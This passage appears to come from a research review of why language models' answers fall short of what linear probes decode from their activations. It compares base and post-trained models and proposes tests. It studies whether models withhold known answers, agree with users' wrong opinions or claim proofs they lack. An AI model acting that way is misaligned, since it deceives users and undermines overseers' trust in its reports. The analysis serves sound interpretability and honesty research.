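| Misplaced decision threshold | Gap in accuracy, but little or none in $d'$ or AUC | Larger or smaller gap, since training can move the threshold either way |
| Weak readout | Gap in both accuracy and $d'$, even with a good prompt | Smaller gap if the training included the task |
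| A probe that learned the task itself | Gap that also appears with random weights or with the words alone | Similar gap, unless the answers improve |

Only the reward and withholding explanations predict that the base model will have no gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy. If the base model does have a gap on a task, these two explanations cannot fully explain the results for that task, but either could still add to the gap in the instruction-tuned model. The other five explanations all allow a gap in both models, so comparing the models cannot distinguish among those five.

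### The argument from base models

Someone who doubts that assistant training causes the gap could argue as follows:

1. The base model shows a gap.
2. The base model had no assistant training.
3. The base model understood the question.
4. The gap in the post-trained model has the same cause.

Therefore, assistant training is not needed to explain the gap in the post-trained model.

The first two premises are enough to support the weaker conclusion that some gaps arise without assistant training. The third is needed because a base model that continues a question as if it were part of a worksheet is not failing to use what it represents. The fourth extends the conclusion to the instruction-tuned model that people use.

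### Whether the base model has a gap

A misplaced decision threshold can cause part of the gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) suspect that rewarding models for pleasing answers makes what they tell users differ from what they compute. They gave Qwen3 models a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions contained a single change that made them invalid. The post-trained 0.6B model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe tested on logical structures absent from its training data was right 90% of the time.

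The model's output scores already contained most of this information. The difference between the scores for "YES" and "NO" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe. But the average difference lay 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would switch to "NO". When Villuri and colleagues subtracted one fitted number from every difference, accuracy on unseen structures rose to 81%. Signal-detection theory predicts almost exactly this. An AUC of 0.887 corresponds to a $d'$ of 1.71, and the best possible threshold then gives an accuracy of

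$$\Phi(d'/2) = \Phi(0.86) \approx 80\%.$$

The threshold thus accounted for 31 of the 40 points between the probe and the answers.

The base version of the same model had the same problem. It answered "YES" almost every time, with an AUC of 0.91 and an average 2.6 standard deviations too high. So post-training did not create the misplaced threshold. The offset was larger after post-training, but that may be an effect of format, because the two versions had different prompts. The 4B base model's threshold was already in about the right place, and 91% of its answers were correct.

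#### Below-chance answers

Laubrock points out, in response to the threshold account, that a misplaced threshold does not change the order of the scores, so it cannot explain why a model ranks false statements above true ones. The Apertus base model had a $d'$ of −0.88 on negated statements. It was right about half the time because it answered "False" to nearly all of them. Correcting the threshold by placing it midway between the two classes would have lowered its accuracy to $\Phi(-0.44)$, or 33%.

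Villuri and colleagues found a similar case in the post-trained Qwen3 4B. When the model had to answer with A or B instead of "YES" or "NO", the AUC fell to 0.03 for one order of the options. The model separated the conclusions almost perfectly but swapped the letters. Fitting a threshold left accuracy at about 50%.

Below-chance accuracy is not enough to show that a model is deliberately concealing the right answer, even though the model has to use that answer in some way to avoid it so consistently. The Apertus base model was not rewarded for concealing anything, and it may simply have answered as if the word "not" were absent.

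#### Probes that learn the task

A gap can also appear because the probe has learned to recognise wrong answers from their wording. To test for this, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, so that nothing in it determined whether the conclusion followed. A probe still reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.96 with the premises, so many of the altered conclusions evidently sounded implausible on their own.

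The exception was a group of conclusions that kept the same words but swapped the roles of two things in the sentence. For these, the AUC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them, which is much better evidence that the network had computed what followed from the premises.

Free-text answers make this problem worse. When the models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness better than a probe on the 4B model's activations (0.95 against 0.82 under a strict definition of correctness). The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader could spot from the text alone.

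#### Answers that lose to a rival word

Earlier evidence on world facts in base models was limited to two old models and one prompt per experiment. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, add newer models and a control with random labels. They put three solved examples before each of 500 questions from PopQA, a set of facts about people, places and works. They compared what they could decode from the middle layers with the first word the model would produce.

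A failure counts as "readable" if a probe scores the first token of the right answer above up to eight tokens from other answers to the same type of question. Whether the model produces that token depends on the selection margin at the end of the network,

$$M = x \cdot w_{\text{right}} - x \cdot w_{\text{rival}},$$

where $x$ is the final activation after rescaling, $w_{\text{right}}$ is the output matrix's column for the right token, and $w_{\text{rival}}$ is the column for its strongest competitor. If $M$ is negative, the answer starts with the wrong word even though a probe may find the right one earlier.

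Most of the eight models in the main experiment were base models, but two pairs allow a comparison:

| Model | Failures in 500 questions | Readable with probe | Readable with random-label probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 383 | 27.2% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 399 | 27.8% | 11.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, base | 409 | 30.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, instruct | 426 | 30.3% | 10.6% |

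The random-label probe was right about 11% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among nine candidates. The real probe found the right token more than twice as often in all four models. It still missed the right token in about 70% of the questions the models got wrong, so a missing or inaccessible fact may be the more common problem. The table also leaves out questions that the model got right and the probe might have got wrong, so it does not give the net gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy.

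Ruscio and Thompson attribute the readable failures to weak support for the right token. When they raised that support to the level typical of the model's successes, the right token ranked first in 83% to 92% of all failures, compared with less than 1% after a random change of the same size. But this intervention uses the correct answer to choose which token to raise, and raising any token's support far enough will usually make it rank first. The result therefore does not establish that weak support caused the original errors.

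Two other results count against the simple view that the model almost gives the right answer. Readable failures were 7 to 16 points harder to repair than unreadable ones with a similar margin. After the repair, only 31% to 38% of the full answers were correct, because most continued wrongly after the right first token.

A constant preference for common words does not explain the failures either, at least not by itself. Removing the direction associated with word frequency put the right token first in only 2% to 5% of them. The model's average activation did already favour the rival in 67% to 82% of failures, and tokens that are frequent in ordinary text tended to get higher scores, a pattern that resembles a misplaced threshold across a whole vocabulary.

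### Whether the base model had no assistant training

For Pythia this premise is fairly safe because of the age of its training text. For newer models it is often false if "assistant training" includes imitation of assistant-style text. Ettinger and colleagues describe the mid-training of OLMo 3, the stage after the main part of pretraining, and list what went into its 100 billion tokens:

| Material in OLMo 3's mid-training | Share of tokens |
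|---|---|
| Dialogues from the Tülu 3 SFT collection | 1.1% |
| Flan, a collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions | 5.0% |
| Worked reasoning, much of it written by other AI models | 8.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini wrote from Reddit discussions | 5.9% |

They added the dialogues and the reasoning to prepare the base model for post-training. In a test on an earlier version of the mix, including this material raised the average score on base-model benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7.

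A base model can have trained on over a million example dialogues and still produce gibberish when a prompt uses the chat template, so a researcher who tests only whether it recognises the template could easily miss that training. Ettinger and colleagues removed the template and its special tokens and separated the turns with blank lines. With the special tokens left in, the model had printed them in its answers, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems had dropped from 49% to zero because the scorer could no longer find the answers.

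This may explain why, in the paired results, the OLMo 2 base model failed on negated statements but the OLMo 3 base model judged them perfectly. Before post-training, OLMo 3 had trained on a large sample of the Tülu 3 collection, in which Laubrock found requests to judge whether a statement is true. OLMo 2's mid-training data also contained instructions, with 17 billion tokens of Flan according to *OLMo-Detect*, so instruction data in general was not enough. The two models differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested whether the Tülu 3 dialogues caused the difference in results.

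The premise is easier to defend if it means only that the model was never rewarded for pleasing answers, because mid-training uses the same next-token loss as the rest of pretraining. But a base model can still copy habits from text written by post-trained models, including habits they learned through rewards. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that such text cannot be ruled out in the training data of recent base models such as Llama and Mistral, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean alternative.

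*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a controlled comparison between two runs of a small model. Both runs continue from the same pretraining checkpoint for 50,000 steps and differ only in whether 7% of the data consists of instructions. With the instructions, accuracy rose from 43.8% to 51.2% on MMLU and from 61.6% to 78.9% on easy science questions, but accuracy at choosing the most plausible continuation of a text fell from 63.2% to 57.8%.

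Both models would normally count as base models, and neither had any post-training. Probing the two would show whether the instructions only narrowed the gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy or also added knowledge. If probe accuracy was the same in both, the size of a base model's gap would depend on seven percent of its late training data.

### Whether the base model understood the question

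Pretraining does not reward a base model for answering questions. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, describes answering questions correctly as a goal of post-training, not pretraining. Researchers usually add solved examples to make the task clear.

However, an improvement with examples does not prove that the model had misunderstood the task. Four examples raised the accuracy of the post-trained Qwen3 0.6B on the logic task from 50% to 82%. Villuri and colleagues found that the AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, while the average score moved from 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold to almost exactly on it. The examples therefore mainly corrected the model's preference for "YES".

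In the authorship task, by contrast, examples often raised $d'$, so they changed which texts the model rated as more AI-like. This is consistent with the model having relied on the wrong features to identify AI text. Accuracy alone would not have distinguished the two cases.

A prompt can be clear enough for a base model to answer most questions and still lower its accuracy on others. Ruscio and Thompson looked for questions that a model got right with one layout and wrong with another. They copied the activation at the last position, about three quarters of the way up the network, from the successful prompt into the failing one. This made the correct token the model's top prediction in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the activation came from a different question. The layout had therefore changed how strongly the network retrieved that particular fact.

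### Whether both gaps have the same cause

Suppose a base model and its post-trained version judge 200 statements, half of them true. Each prompt also includes a user's opinion, which is correct for half of the true statements and half of the false ones. A probe classifies 90% of the statements correctly in both models.

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| What it answers | Always "True" | Whatever the user believes |
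| Answer accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Gap | 40 points | 40 points |
| Statements it gets wrong | The 100 false ones | The 100 with a wrong opinion |
| Gap without the opinion | 40 points | 0 points |

In this invented case, post-training has corrected the threshold and taught the model to agree with the user, and the gap is as large as before. Only 50 statements are wrong in both models, the overlap expected by chance. A researcher who compared only the sizes of the gaps would wrongly conclude that assistant training had no effect on the gap.

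Something close to this happened to Qwen3 0.6B in the study by Villuri and colleagues. With the base model's plain prompt, the base version had an AUC of 0.91 and answered "YES" almost every time, while the post-trained version had an AUC of only 0.60. If the scores are normally distributed, the best threshold would raise the base version's accuracy to about 83% but the post-trained version's to only 57%.

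Both versions would have an accuracy near 50% on this prompt, so if a probe did equally well on both, the gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy would be similar in each. Adjusting one number would close most of the gap in the base version but almost none of it in the post-trained version. The researchers did not report probes for the base version, and the plain prompt was an unusual input for the post-trained one, so the case is only suggestive.

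The cause can also change with model size. The post-trained Qwen3 8B had no threshold problem on the logic task and was right 94% of the time when it had to choose between the two words. When it could write freely, its accuracy was 85%, mainly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither word.

Ruscio and Thompson found nearly equal shares of readable failures in the base and instruct models they tested. This is compatible with a common cause, but it would be better evidence for one if the same questions were readable failures in both versions of a model.

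### What the argument does not establish

Even if all four premises hold, they show only that assistant training is not *needed* to explain the gap. Training may still have contributed to it. For example, if the gap is 20 points both before and after training, training could have removed 15 points by clarifying the task and added 15 by rewarding agreement. The conclusion also covers only the prompts in the experiment, which may not include any where a user states a wrong opinion.

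The argument also does not establish that a base model withholds the right answer. Withholding means computing the right answer but giving another because concealment serves some purpose, and next-token prediction does not reward that. A base model can continue a story in which a character lies about where Bokaro is, but it is then correctly predicting the character's words, much as it predicts a popular misconception when the surrounding text suggests that the author believes it.

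Evidence from base models can show that a gap of similar size between probe accuracy and answer accuracy may have a more ordinary cause than withholding, but it cannot rule out withholding in a post-trained model.

### A gap that appears only after post-training

If the base model's answers match the probe and the post-trained model's do not, a readout that was already weak in pretraining does not explain the mismatch on those items. It is also less likely that the probe learned the task itself, because that should have produced a gap in the base model too. Reward pressure could still explain the mismatch, as in the logic puzzles where a model learned to claim proofs it did not have, but so could changes unrelated to honesty.

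Prompt format alone can produce a large gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compared the same weights under two templates, one of which made the model reason at length before answering. The probe's AUC differed by at most 0.004 between templates. Answer accuracy fell from 29.1% to 12.8% with the reasoning template, and from 27.9% to 1.2% when the researchers inserted an error into the problem. Reward could not have caused the difference because the weights were the same. A comparison between a base model on plain prompts and a post-trained model on chat prompts could include a format effect this large.

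Sharpening can also create a gap if the researcher counts a question as answered correctly when any of several samples contains the answer. SFT can teach errors by imitation if its example answers are wrong, even without rewarding the model for winning anyone's approval.

### Tests that separate the remaining explanations

In each case, comparing checkpoints leaves several possible explanations. Each test below checks a prediction of one explanation, but some results also fit a second. For example, a classifier on the output scores should do much worse than the probe if the readout is weak, but also if the probe learned the task itself. To tell these two apart, the researcher also has to train the probe on activations from a model with random weights and on the words alone.

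| Explanation | Added test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | Fit one number to the output scores on separate items | Accuracy rises close to the probe's |
| Weak readout | Train a classifier on the output scores, using a clear prompt | It does much worse than the probe |
| Misunderstanding | Add solved examples and compare $d'$ | The order of the answers improves, not just their accuracy |
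| Imitation of human error | Compare misconceptions with equally obscure facts that have no popular wrong answer | The gap appears only for the misconceptions |
| Probe that learned the task | Train the probe on random weights and on the words alone | It does nearly as well |
| Reward for pleasing | Let the user state the right opinion, then a wrong one | The answers follow the opinion both times |
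| Reward for guessing | Repeat the training with a larger penalty for wrong answers | Guessing declines |
| Withholding | Ask for the same fact where concealment would not have paid | The model answers correctly there, whatever the user believes |
| Changed format | Give both checkpoints the same prompts | The gap disappears |
| Sharpening | Compare top choices, or fit a temperature | The gap disappears |

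More than one test can come back positive, since a gap can have several causes. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) applied the threshold and readout tests to models that classify recordings. It fitted a decision rule to the scores of the answer options and compared this rule with a probe. On an emotional speech dataset, the rule gained 19.7 points for Qwen2-Audio and the probe gained another 6.0. For Phi-4 Multimodal, the rule gained 7.5 points and the probe another 36.8. A better decision rule would therefore close most of the gap in Qwen2-Audio but only a small part of it in Phi-4 Multimodal.

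The test for guessing requires new training runs. Stating the penalty in the prompt would be much easier, but current models respond too weakly for that to settle the matter. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) used prompts with a scoring rule that made answering worthwhile only above a certain probability of being right, and the prompts also stated that probability. When the required probability rose by 40 points, the level at which OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 models switched from declining to answering rose by only 7 to 31 points, and in Tülu 3 models it fell. A model that keeps guessing under a stated penalty may therefore have learned to guess, or it may be failing to apply the rule.
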